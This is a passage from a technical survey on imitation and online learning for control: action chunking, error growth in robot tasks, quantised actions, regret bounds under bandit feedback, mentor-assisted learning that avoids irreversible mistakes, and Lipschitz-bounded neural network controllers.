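The bound depends on there being a 1-Lipschitz policy that accurately predicts the expert's actions over the whole chunk, and such a policy may not exist. If the next state is s + a and the expert always chooses a = s, the state doubles at every step. The expert's action i steps later is then 2ⁱs, which no 1-Lipschitz function of s can match. A smooth function can predict far ahead only if the expert's closed loop doesn't spread states apart too quickly.

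Errors also avoid exponential growth when the action is a target position that the robot arm reaches almost at once. The next state then hardly depends on the current one, so L_x is close to 0 and K is close to 1. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues give a loss of order H²ε without chunking and H²ε/k with it.

Their experiments suggest that compounding errors only partly explain why chunking works. The table shows percentage success rates on simulated manipulation tasks learned from human demonstrations.

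| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, average of 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the human's action was easiest to predict from an observation ten steps old. People often pause, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy given only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted. Such pauses violate the assumption in all the theory above that the expert's action depends only on the current state.

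A fixed delay was not enough to match chunking on the Robomimic tasks, but choosing the delay at random at each step came much closer. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also acts like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Combining several separately trained policies raised the success rate on Tool Hang to 87.6%.

### How errors grow in robot tasks

Another explanation of chunking assumes stable dynamics. If errors fade in open loop, a long enough chunk gives each error time to die out before the policy reacts to it. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

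Goyal changed one action by about as much as the policy's typical prediction error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured the new run's distance from the original over the next 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted trend showed the distance at least halving over those steps, and as unstable if it showed the distance at least doubling. The trend also had to be statistically clear in both cases.

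Between 0% and 5.5% of states were stable and between 3% and 31% were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states. The rest, at least two-thirds in every case, were unresolved. With an eight-step window, the unstable share rose to between 40% and 85%, while the stable share remained below 7%. Errors typically grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off.

Goyal also let the policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. Confidently stable states were again rare, with 3 to 88 per task compared with hundreds of others. Reacting to new observations often stopped an error from growing but seldom made it shrink.

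These results are hard to reconcile with strong damping, though they do not rule out weak damping. Halving a distance in 24 steps requires a ρ of about 0.97. A system with ρ = 0.99 would reduce the distance by only 21% in that time, and Goyal's method would leave its states unresolved. But in every task the distance typically grew slightly, which doesn't suggest weak damping. A plausible reason is that many robot arms receive commands as relative movements. One wrong movement then leaves the arm displaced, and replaying the later commands does not bring it back.

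Exponential growth over a long run looks equally uncommon in these data, since most errors level off. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic theorems assume a single rate for the whole state space, but the measured rates differed widely between states of the same task.

### Rounding actions into bins

Many recent robot controllers use the same architecture as language models and produce actions as tokens from a finite list. This requires *quantisation*, replacing each real-valued action with a nearby one from the list. With a finite list, a learner can match the expert's choice exactly, as the theory for discrete actions requires. However, the rounding causes an error in the action that more data cannot remove.

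Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the regret due to rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon under two conditions. The dynamics must satisfy a version of incremental stability that allows for random noise. The quantised policies must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that the random actions at any two nearby states can be paired so that they agree, exactly or within a small tolerance, with high probability.

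Cao and Xie show that when a deterministic Lipschitz learner copies a Lipschitz expert, its errors can still grow exponentially. The Lipschitz condition allows every small displacement to cause a small further error in the action, and these errors can multiply. Under the probabilistic condition, a small displacement usually causes no further error beyond the tolerance, and stable dynamics then shrink the displacement.

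Suppose the cart's operator applies a force of −2p − 3v on average, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is one newton. In two states 0.01 apart, the average forces differ by at most 0.03 newtons. If the random draws are paired as they were earlier for two noisy policies, the forces are identical at least 98.8% of the time, and rounding cannot make them agree less often. Without the noise, the forces would almost always differ slightly, and two states whose forces fell on either side of a rounding threshold would get different rounded forces every time.

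The rounding method also matters. Dividing the motor's range into 200 equal bins limits the rounding error to 0.05 newtons in every state. Some systems instead learn from the demonstrations which values to round to, which can make the average rounding error on those demonstrations very small. Cao and Xie show that such a learned quantiser can still violate the smoothness condition and lead to large regret, while equal bins are better behaved. They also propose a method that uses a learned dynamics model and needs no smoothness condition on the quantised policy.

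## Learning while acting: regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

An *online* learner learns while acting, with no separate training phase. Its states can arrive in any order, including the worst order for the learner, so this setting drops premise 4 of the standard argument, that training states are drawn independently from the distribution met in use.

A controller might set a greenhouse heater's power every hour based on the outdoor temperature and wind speed. In round t, the learner observes the state x_t, chooses an action a_t, and incurs a loss ℓ_t(a_t) between 0 and 1. The loss function may change from round to round, for instance because electricity prices vary.

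Without a distribution of states there is no expected loss to bound, so the guarantees bound the regret instead. After T rounds, the regret against L-Lipschitz policies is

Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − min over L-Lipschitz π of Σ ℓ_t(π(x_t)).

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best L-Lipschitz policy, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round tends to zero. With no limit on L, the comparison policy can pick the ideal action for every state separately, and no learner can make its average regret tend to zero if the losses are random. If L is too low, every policy in the class may perform badly, so a learner with low regret may perform badly too.

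### One ball at a time

Hazan and Megiddo (2007), in *Online Learning with Prior Knowledge*, gave a simple algorithm for this problem. It covers the state space with balls as the states arrive and learns one action per ball. They assume the losses are convex, so the loss curve has no separate dips, and that the learner sees the whole loss function after each round.

1. Fix a radius ε and start with no balls.
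2. When a state arrives, find the nearest ball centre and take the action stored there. In the first round, take any action.
3. Once the loss function is known, move that action a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. If the result is outside the allowed range, replace it with the nearest allowed action.
4. If the state is within ε of the centre, store the improved action at that centre. Otherwise, make the state a new centre and store the improved action there.

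Regret comes both from the rounds spent finding a good action for each ball and from using a single action per ball, which cannot match a policy that varies within the ball. Suppose there are two state variables, 10,000 rounds and a radius of 0.1. Ignoring constants, there are at most 100 balls, with 100 rounds each on average. Learning the best constant action over n rounds incurs regret of order √n, so each ball contributes about 10 and all of them together about 1,000. A 1-Lipschitz policy varies by about 0.1 within a ball, which adds another 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

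For d state variables, the two terms are of order √(T/ε^d) and εT. They balance at ε = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). If the states all lie in a subspace of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d.

Hazan and Megiddo also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below order T^((d−1)/d) when d is at least 2. They divide the unit cube into T small cubes of side δ = T^(−1/d) and present the centre of each one once. The action a lies between −1 and 1, and a coin flip decides whether the loss is a or −a. Since the learner acts before the coin flip, its expected loss is zero. In hindsight, an L-Lipschitz policy can choose the better of Lδ/2 and −Lδ/2 at each centre, because these actions differ by Lδ and the centres are at least δ apart. Its loss is then −Lδ/2 in every round, so the learner's expected regret is at least ½L·T^((d−1)/d). For d = 1, a different construction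 gives a lower bound of order √T.

Dividing these two bounds by T gives average regrets that match the two rates for independent samples. The upper bound becomes T^(−1/(d+2)), the rate of a covering argument with a single scale. The lower bound becomes T^(−1/d), the rate that chaining achieves in three or more dimensions. Alexander Rakhlin and colleagues proved in 2015 that online learners can also reach T^(−1/d), but their proof gave no algorithm.

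*Algorithmic Chaining and the Role of Partial Feedback in Online Nonparametric Learning* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gaillard and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that doesn't require convex losses. It arranges covers of the policy class in a tree, from coarse to fine, and a small learner at each node chooses among the branches below it. The policies below a fine node are almost identical, so choosing the wrong one adds very little loss. The regret is of order T^((d−1)/d) for d of at least 2, up to logarithmic factors. With full information, the exponent is therefore the same as when states are independent.

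This depends on having a list of near copies before the first round. A cover in the maximum norm provides one, because policies that are close in that norm nearly agree in every state. Cohen and Mannor (2017), in *Online Learning with Many Experts*, study the case where the learner can discover which candidates are similar only from the losses as they arrive. For independent data, the regret still depends on the logarithm of the covering number N. For arbitrary sequences, they show that such a dependence is impossible even in very simple cases, and their own bound contains the much larger term √(NT).

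Kuzborskij and Cesa-Bianchi (2017) extend Hazan and Megiddo's algorithm so that it also learns the metric during the run, by estimating the directions in which the target function is smoother.

### Seeing only the loss of the chosen action

In the greenhouse, the learner sees how well its chosen heater setting worked, but usually not how well other settings would have worked. This is called *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. The learner therefore has to try different actions to find out how good they are.

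Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe a bandit version of the ball algorithm. It requires losses that are Lipschitz in the action.

1. Choose a radius ε and a finite grid of actions such that every action lies within ε of a grid point.
2. When a state arrives outside all existing balls, create a new ball around it, with its own copy of a bandit algorithm called Exp3.
3. Use the copy of Exp3 that belongs to the nearest centre. It keeps a weight for each grid action and draws an action at random, favouring those with larger weights.
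4. Observe the loss and divide it by the probability with which Exp3 chose that action. This makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 did not try the action, so the estimate is correct on average.
5. Lower the action's weight according to the estimated loss. The other balls do not change.

With p action variables, the grid has about 1/ε^p actions. Exp3 has regret of order √(Kn) after n rounds with K actions, up to a logarithmic factor, so the balls together contribute about √(T/ε^(d+p)) to the regret. Rounding states and actions adds about εT. The best radius is ε = T^(−1/(d+p+2)), which gives regret of order T^((d+p+1)/(d+p+2)).

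The average regret is therefore T^(−1/(d+p+2)), the same exponent that Haußmann and colleagues found for learning from recorded transitions with continuous actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 10^(d+p+2) rounds. That is 10,000 rounds for one state variable and one action variable, and a billion for six state variables and one action variable. The greenhouse heater, with two state variables, would need 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

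The table compares rates for a single action variable between 0 and 1, with at least two state variables.

| Losses the learner sees | Shape of the loss | Regret | Rounds for 0.1, d = 2 | Rounds for 0.1, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every action | Lipschitz | T^((d−1)/d) | 100 | 1 million |
| the chosen action and all higher ones | Lipschitz | T^((d−1/3)/(d+2/3)) | 460 | 4.6 million |
| the chosen action | convex | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | 10,000 | 100 million |
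| the chosen action | Lipschitz | T^((d+2)/(d+3)) | 100,000 | 1 billion |

The second row comes from auctions in which the seller sets a minimum price. A seller who sets a low minimum sees the bids and can work out what any higher minimum would have earned, but a seller who sets a high minimum learns less about lower ones.

Nobody has proved that the rate in the last row is the best possible. A matching lower bound exists for a harder problem, in which only the combined function ℓ_t(π(x)) has to be Lipschitz, but it doesn't seem to apply when the policy and the loss are each Lipschitz. With no state variables, the dependence on p is unavoidable in general. Chaining may not help with bandit feedback, because it relies on small differences in loss producing small regret, and Gerchinovitz and Lattimore showed in 2016 that bandit learners cannot always achieve this.

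### A benchmark for losses that jump

Many losses are not Lipschitz in the action. If a customer will pay at most 60 cents, a price of 60 cents earns 60 cents and a price of 61 cents earns nothing. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) handles such cases by changing the benchmark instead of restricting the losses.

For actions between 0 and 1, smoothing replaces each policy's action a with a random draw from the interval between a − h and a + h, cut off at 0 and 1. The width h is the *bandwidth*. Regret is measured against the best smoothed policy. For M policies over T rounds, it is of order √(T log M / h), without any smoothness assumption on the losses, the policies or the states. Trying one action gives information about every smoothed action within h of it, so the problem behaves as if it had about 1/h actions.

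For example, suppose the loss of action a is 1/4 + 1.5|a − 1/2|, except at a single unknown point where it is 1/10. No learner can find that point in finitely many rounds, so regret against the best action grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Smoothing replaces each action in the benchmark with a random draw from nearby actions. The draw almost never hits the special point, so the best smoothed action is 1/2, which a learner can find.

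One of their algorithms keeps a weight for every policy on the list. In each round it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight, draws an action from that policy's interval and observes the loss. It estimates the loss of every smoothed policy that could have produced the same action, using the same correction as Exp3, and lowers those policies' weights accordingly. The algorithm works for arbitrary sequences of states and losses, but its computing time grows with the length of the list.

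Suppose we judge each of the cart's decisions separately and use the nine policies that covered its class of linear controllers, with a bandwidth of 0.05, which corresponds to one newton in either direction. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 against the smoothed policies takes about 4,400 rounds. With a million policies, it takes about 28,000 rounds, regardless of the number of state variables.

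The method also works for Lipschitz losses. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, smoothing changes it by at most Lh. Choosing h to balance this change against the regret gives a bound of order T^(2/3)(L log M)^(1/3) relative to the original policies. If the list is a cover of all Lipschitz policies, log M is the metric entropy of that class, and the bound becomes T^((d+2)/(d+3)), as in the last row of the table.

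Regret is higher when the learner doesn't know the right bandwidth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order √T/h for all bandwidths at once, compared with √(T/h) for a bandwidth known in advance, which is a tenfold difference at h = 0.01. They prove that no algorithm can achieve the better rate for every h simultaneously. A learner that does well against a wide bandwidth can't explore enough to find a narrow interval with even lower losses. Similarly, when the Lipschitz constant of the loss is unknown, the factor L^(1/3) becomes √L. With recorded data, by contrast, structural risk minimisation could select a policy's Lipschitz constant with almost no extra data, because every candidate can be evaluated on the same recording.

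The smoothed benchmark is weak when good actions lie in a narrow range. If the loss is 0 within a band of width 0.02 and 1 everywhere else, the best smoothed policy with h = 0.05 still has a loss of 0.8, so a learner that only matches it also performs poorly.

### When actions change later states

All the regret bounds above evaluate the comparison policy on the states the learner encountered. This is reasonable for the greenhouse, because the heater does not affect the weather. But if a bad controller leaves a cart stuck in a corner, the best policy for that corner may be no better than the learner's, in which case the regret stops growing. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also assume that the environment fixes the sequence of states and losses in advance, which rules out a cart moved by the controller.

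In *Policy Zooming*, Kar and Singh (2026) compare the learner with a policy that runs on its own trajectory. Let J(π) be the long-run average reward of policy π. The regret after T steps is T times the highest J in the policy class, minus the learner's total reward.

They assume that the reward is Lipschitz and that the dynamics are Lipschitz in total variation, which excludes the cart's deterministic dynamics. They also assume *uniform ergodicity*, meaning that under each policy in the class, the distribution of states approaches one long-run distribution from every starting state, and the difference after t steps is at most Cα^t for some α below 1. The effect of any past mistake therefore fades exponentially.

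From these assumptions they prove that J is Lipschitz in the policy, under the maximum norm. Its constant is at most

L_r + L_P/(2(1 − α)) · (⌈log C / log(1/α)⌉ + 1),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With L_r = 0.5, L_P = 1, C = 2 and α = 0.9, this is 40.5. It has no K^H term, because fading memory limits how long a difference in action can matter.

Similar policies have similar average rewards, so the learner can treat each policy as one arm of a bandit, as Kar and Singh's model-free algorithm does.

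1. Keep a list of active policies, each with a ball around it in the space of policies. The ball's radius reflects the uncertainty about that policy's average reward, so it shrinks as the policy accumulates more steps.
2. If the balls no longer cover the whole class, activate a policy outside them.
3. Score each active policy by its observed average reward plus a bonus proportional to its radius.
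4. Run the policy with the highest score for as many steps as it has already run in total, or for one step if it is new. Then return to step 2.

The learner soon stops choosing a poor policy, whose ball therefore stays large and continues to cover its neighbours, so the learner never has to try them. It runs good policies for more steps, which shrinks their balls and opens gaps around them. The learner activates new policies in these gaps, and so *zooms* in on the promising part of the class.

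The regret is of order T^(1 − 1/(z+2)), up to logarithms, where z is the *zooming dimension*. This means that covering the policies whose average reward is within about γ of the best takes on the order of γ^(−z) balls of radius proportional to γ.

In a class with two parameters, z is at most 2 if policies with different parameters differ enough in their actions. In the worst case, many different policies are nearly optimal, and reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. On an easy instance, the average reward falls in proportion to the distance from the best policy. All policies whose average reward is within γ of the best then lie in a region of size proportional to γ, which a fixed number of balls can cover for any γ. So z is zero, the regret is of order √T, and reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 steps. To run the algorithm, the user does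 not need to know in advance which case applies.

For the class of all L-Lipschitz policies, however, the number of balls can grow exponentially in (L/γ)^d, which is faster than any power of 1/γ. The bound is then vacuous unless very few policies are close to optimal.

Kar and Singh tested zooming on a sensor that decides when to send readings over an unreliable radio link, using policies whose two parameters set a threshold for transmitting. Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps each, zooming earned more reward on average than a method that spread its candidates evenly over the class. In a second task, an agent swims up a river, and the optimal policy is always to swim as hard as possible. Policy classes with two or three parameters did better than a class with one, although all three contain the optimal policy, so the number of parameters alone predicted performance poorly.

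### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Uniform ergodicity fails for a cart that can fall off the end of its track and cannot get back on. A good policy keeps the cart on the track if the cart starts in the middle, but a cart that starts on the floor stays there under any policy, so the long-run distribution depends on the starting state.

Low average regret is also a poor goal when mistakes are irreversible. An average regret of 0.001 over 10,000 rounds is compatible with ten crashes. The difficulty is most severe in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

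One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to let the learner ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this with a *mentor* who has a fixed policy π. When the learner asks for help in state x, the mentor shows it the action π(x), and the learner takes that action. The set of possible actions is finite.

Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the current round if the learner takes action a in state x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes μ, only whether a catastrophe occurred. The regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's, both evaluated on the states the learner visits.

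The learner has two goals: as T grows, its total regret (not just the average) and the proportion of rounds in which it asks for help should both tend to zero. Total regret can be lower in longer runs because the learner knows T and can be more careful when T is large. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, low regret doesn't protect against one.

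### Local generalisation

The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which requires that for all states x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Both terms concern state x, but the first uses the mentor's action for x and the second uses the mentor's action for another state x′. If the two states are close, taking the action for x′ in state x must be almost as safe as asking the mentor again.

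A Lipschitz mentor policy satisfies local generalisation if μ is Lipschitz in the action, because nearby states then have similar mentor actions, and similar actions are similarly safe. Local generalisation itself limits only the consequences of using the wrong action, not how much the mentor's action changes between states, so it doesn't require a distance between actions.

The vehicle approaching an obstacle shows that local generalisation can hold even when the mentor's policy is not Lipschitz. Suppose the vehicle chooses left or right once and cannot change direction later. The mentor steers left if the vehicle is left of the obstacle's centre and right otherwise. This policy has no Lipschitz constant, but a vehicle within 0.2 of the centre can pass safely on either side. Copying the mentor's action from another state therefore causes a collision only if the two states are more than 0.2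 apart, so local generalisation holds with L = 5.

Plaut and colleagues also show that the condition holds with constant 2L if the mentor is optimal and, for each action, μ is L-Lipschitz in the state. The mentor's action at x′ is at least as safe there as any other, including the action that is best at x. The safety of each of these two actions differs by at most L·d(x, x′) between the two states, so at x the mentor's action from x′ is at most 2L·d(x, x′) less safe than the best action.

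### Why smoothness is not enough

Local generalisation alone does not allow a learner to become independent of its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries to the mentor grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the states are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1] and the learner knows L and all the states in advance.

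The proof divides the interval into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other action is equally safe at the section's edges, but its safety falls with slope L towards the middle. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, so a query in one section gives no information about the others.

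Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, and in those sections the learner picks the wrong action half the time. A wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner makes at least 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is at most about 1 in 77,000.

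The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could query each one once. With a million, a wrong action would carry so little risk that the learner would probably survive.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

The mentor policies in this proof become more complicated as T grows, so Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. With two actions, either of two conditions is enough.

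- *Finite Littlestone dimension.* This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any deterministic learner while some policy in the class is always right. If it is finite, the states may arrive in any order.
- *Finite VC dimension and spread-out states.* In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution of states instead of a particular state. No set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

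The threshold policies for the obstacle have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can present the midpoint of the range that might still contain the threshold, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat this on the remaining half forever.

A Lipschitz bound provides neither condition. If we turn each L-Lipschitz policy into a left-or-right rule by comparing its output with 0.5, the resulting class has infinite VC dimension for the same reason that the Lipschitz class has infinite pseudo-dimension.

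The algorithm combines a standard online learner with a test for unfamiliar states.

1. Replace the policy class with a finite list of representatives and give each one the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
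4. Among the stored states, find the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a chosen threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer.
5. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions small. The distance test keeps each one nearly safe, because by local generalisation it lowers the probability of survival by at most L times the threshold. Step 4 considers only states where the mentor took the proposed action, because the mentor's use of a different action nearby is not evidence of whether the proposed action is safe.

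With d state variables, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2d+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4d+1)/(4d+2)), up to logarithms. For example, ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with two state variables and ten billion rounds takes about 100 wrong actions. Each adds at most 0.0001L to the probability of catastrophe, so the total is at most 0.01L. The learner asks the mentor in about 10% of rounds.

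For a single state variable, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm with explicit constants, which handles thresholds whatever order the states arrive in. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval and repeats that answer. Once it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half without an answer. Suppose a vehicle passes the obstacle a million times, with L = 5, starting positions between −1 and 1, and initial intervals about 0.00003 long. The learner asks at most 190,000 times, and the probability that it ever collides is at most 0.02. With 100 million passes and initial intervals of one millionth, it asks in at most 6% of passes, and the probability of any collision is at most 0.002.

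Limited complexity is not enough without local generalisation either. Suppose the mentor chooses action 1 in one short hidden interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any disagreement with the mentor is fatal. The class of such policies has a small VC dimension, but a learner that rarely asks the mentor will probably never find the interval by asking, and will then almost certainly make a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret again tends to 1, even for uniformly distributed states.

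### Irreversible dynamics

The 2024 model evaluates the mentor on the learner's states and rewards only survival. The 2025 paper extends it to systems in which actions change later states, some changes are permanent, and the learner also has to earn reward. The mentor and the learner start from the same state and run separately. The regret is the difference in their expected total rewards, so a learner that ends up in "Hell" keeps accumulating regret.

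The proof has three steps, each of which builds on a guarantee for an easier problem.

1. Start with an online learner that sees the mentor's action in every round, and let it see that action only in a random sample of rounds. If it sees one round in ten, the bound on its mistakes is ten times the bound for that smaller number of rounds.
2. Add the test for unfamiliar states, so that the expected total harm from mistakes is at most L times the threshold times the number of mistakes.
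3. Define "harm" as the change in the distribution of next states that a wrong action causes. Each change can cost at most all the later rewards, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the total harm.

The third step needs no new algorithm. Since the total harm tends to zero, T + 1 times the harm grows more slowly than T. The bound has no K^H term because the two runs usually stay together, as with the paired random draws for noisy policies.

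Both the regret and the number of queries to the mentor are of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ortner and Ryabko had earlier obtained the same exponent for systems in which every mistake is recoverable, so allowing irreversible mistakes does not worsen the exponent when a mentor is available.

The learner becomes independent very slowly when there are many state variables. Ignoring constants, the proportion of rounds with a query falls to 10% after a million rounds with two state variables (about 28 hours at ten decisions per second) and after 10¹⁴ rounds with six (about 317,000 years). Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant supervision when d is large. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the learner doesn't have to cover the whole state space with queries. Their algorithm must also be given the policy class and the full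 state, and computing the list of representatives takes a lot of computation.

### When a safe state lies next to a fatal one

One objection to local generalisation is that danger can begin abruptly. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, an answer about the smaller spot could be fatally wrong for the larger one.

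Local generalisation can hold even where danger begins abruptly, and a cautious mentor makes it much easier to satisfy. Suppose a cart is rolling towards the end of its track, and the mentor's policy is to coast, then brake. If the mentor starts braking half a metre before another step of coasting would make a fall unavoidable, copying "coast" is fatal only in states at least half a metre from any state where the mentor coasts. Local generalisation then holds with L = 2. If the mentor leaves a margin of only one centimetre, L is 100 and the bound on the regret is 50 times as large.

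For cases without such a margin, Plaut and colleagues reply that the state can be any encoding of the situation. A good encoding would place the 3 mm spot and the 3.1 mm spot far apart if they needed different treatment. The learner doesn't have to be given the encoding or the constant L, only the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state in which it has asked for help.

But some encoding always satisfies local generalisation. In the discrete metric, where any two different states are at distance 1, it holds with L = 1 for any mentor and any danger. Every new state is then unfamiliar, so the learner never stops asking for help. A useful encoding has to keep most states close together and separate only those where copying an action from one to the other would be dangerous. The learner must also measure distances in that encoding. If it treats 3.1 mm as familiar because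 it has seen 3 mm, it will not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

The 2025 extension depends even more on the encoding, because it applies local generalisation to the distribution of next states, measured in total variation. Suppose the vehicle near the obstacle chooses a direction at every step. From the same position, left and right lead to positions 0.1 apart, so the total variation is 1 however close the vehicle is to the centre line, and no value of L satisfies the condition there. Random noise in the steering reduces the total variation, but not to zero at the centre line. So in the ordinary encoding by position, the mentor may switch between actions only where both have almost the same immediate effect. An encoding that separates the two sides would remove the problem,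 but it would have to contain the location of the switch, which the learner was supposed to learn from the mentor.

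## Enforcing and certifying a Lipschitz bound in neural network controllers

The policy −2p − 3v has a Lipschitz constant of 3, which we can read off its gains. A neural network may have millions of weights, and we cannot read its steepest slope from any single one. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, meaning that no known method is fast for all such networks.

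Designers therefore use upper bounds, which are enough for the guarantees above because a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 3 is also 5-Lipschitz. The steepest slope found by a search is only a lower bound, and *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) points out that lower bounds cannot certify robustness.

### Multiplying the layers

A standard network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. Its Lipschitz constant is the matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Common activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each linear layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, so the product of these norms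 bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Multiplying the norms of six layers, each with norm 2, gives a Lipschitz bound of 2⁶ = 64, but the network's true constant can be much smaller. Suppose each layer takes two numbers, with odd layers doubling the first and halving the second, and even layers doing the reverse. After six layers, both numbers are back at their original size, so the true constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only when every layer stretches the same direction, which rarely happens.

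Activation functions also make the product bound looser. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both of its layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true constant is 1 because only one of the two units is active at a time.

### Tighter bounds

We can get the exact answer for this network from the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by z and its output by w, then w lies between 0 and z, so w(z − w) is never negative. When x changes by Δ, the inputs of the two units change by Δ and −Δ. Their outputs change by some w₁ and w₂, and the network's output changes by w₁ + w₂. Multiplying out shows that

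(w₁ + w₂)² = Δ² − 2w₁(Δ − w₁) − 2w₂(−Δ − w₂) − (Δ − w₁ + w₂)².

None of the three subtracted terms can be negative, so the output changes by at most |Δ|.

For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers (both 2 in the smaller example) that give the smallest possible factor in front of Δ². This is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) builds this kind of program into training. One version penalises a large bound, and another keeps the bound below a chosen value. The 2020 paper on polynomial optimisation computes a series of increasingly tight upper bounds, using a method that works best for networks with few connections. Both approaches require a lot of computation for large networks.

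### Building the bound into the network

A designer can also choose an architecture that satisfies the bound whatever its weights. The simplest method is *spectral normalisation*, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. *TACO* (2025) trains a controller for acrobatic flight with a variant that computes each layer's norm after every training update and scales the layer down if the norm exceeds a limit k. With n layers, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most kⁿ times the factors that rescale its inputs and outputs. Without rescaling, for example, k must be at most about 1.2 to guarantee that a six-layer network's constant stays below 3.

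Spectral normalisation relies on the product of the layer norms, which can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. In the six-layer example, it would halve every layer's weights. This would reduce the bound from 64 to 1, but it would also reduce the true constant from 1 to 1/64, so the policy would hardly react to the state.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compare spectral normalisation with three less wasteful designs:

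- *Almost orthogonal layers* rescale the columns of each matrix, which tends to bring all its stretching factors close to 1 during training.
- *Cayley layers* use a formula that only produces matrices whose stretching factors are all exactly 1. No direction shrinks, so less of the allowed slope goes to waste.
- *Sandwich layers* place an activation function between two matrices and bound the combination. Individual matrices may then have norms above 1.

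In each case, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and rescaling the network's input or output gives any other bound. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses a similar design to make a robot behave like a simpler reference model, because the stability guarantee requires a known Lipschitz constant.

A network with such a bound satisfies premise 2 of the standard argument, provided the designer chooses the bound before seeing the data.

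### Penalising steepness

Most methods in robotics discourage steep policies without excluding them. CAPS, a common baseline, adds two penalties to the training objective, one for differences between actions at consecutive time steps and one for differences between the actions in a state and a randomly perturbed copy of it. L2C2 penalises the largest ratio of action change to state change near each visited state. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) explains that L2C2 uses a penalty because a hard constraint would need a different limit in each of many small regions.

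One can also subtract a penalty from the reward, but *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) describes how hard its weight is to choose. The policy may do very little if the weight is too large, or keep oscillating if it is too small.

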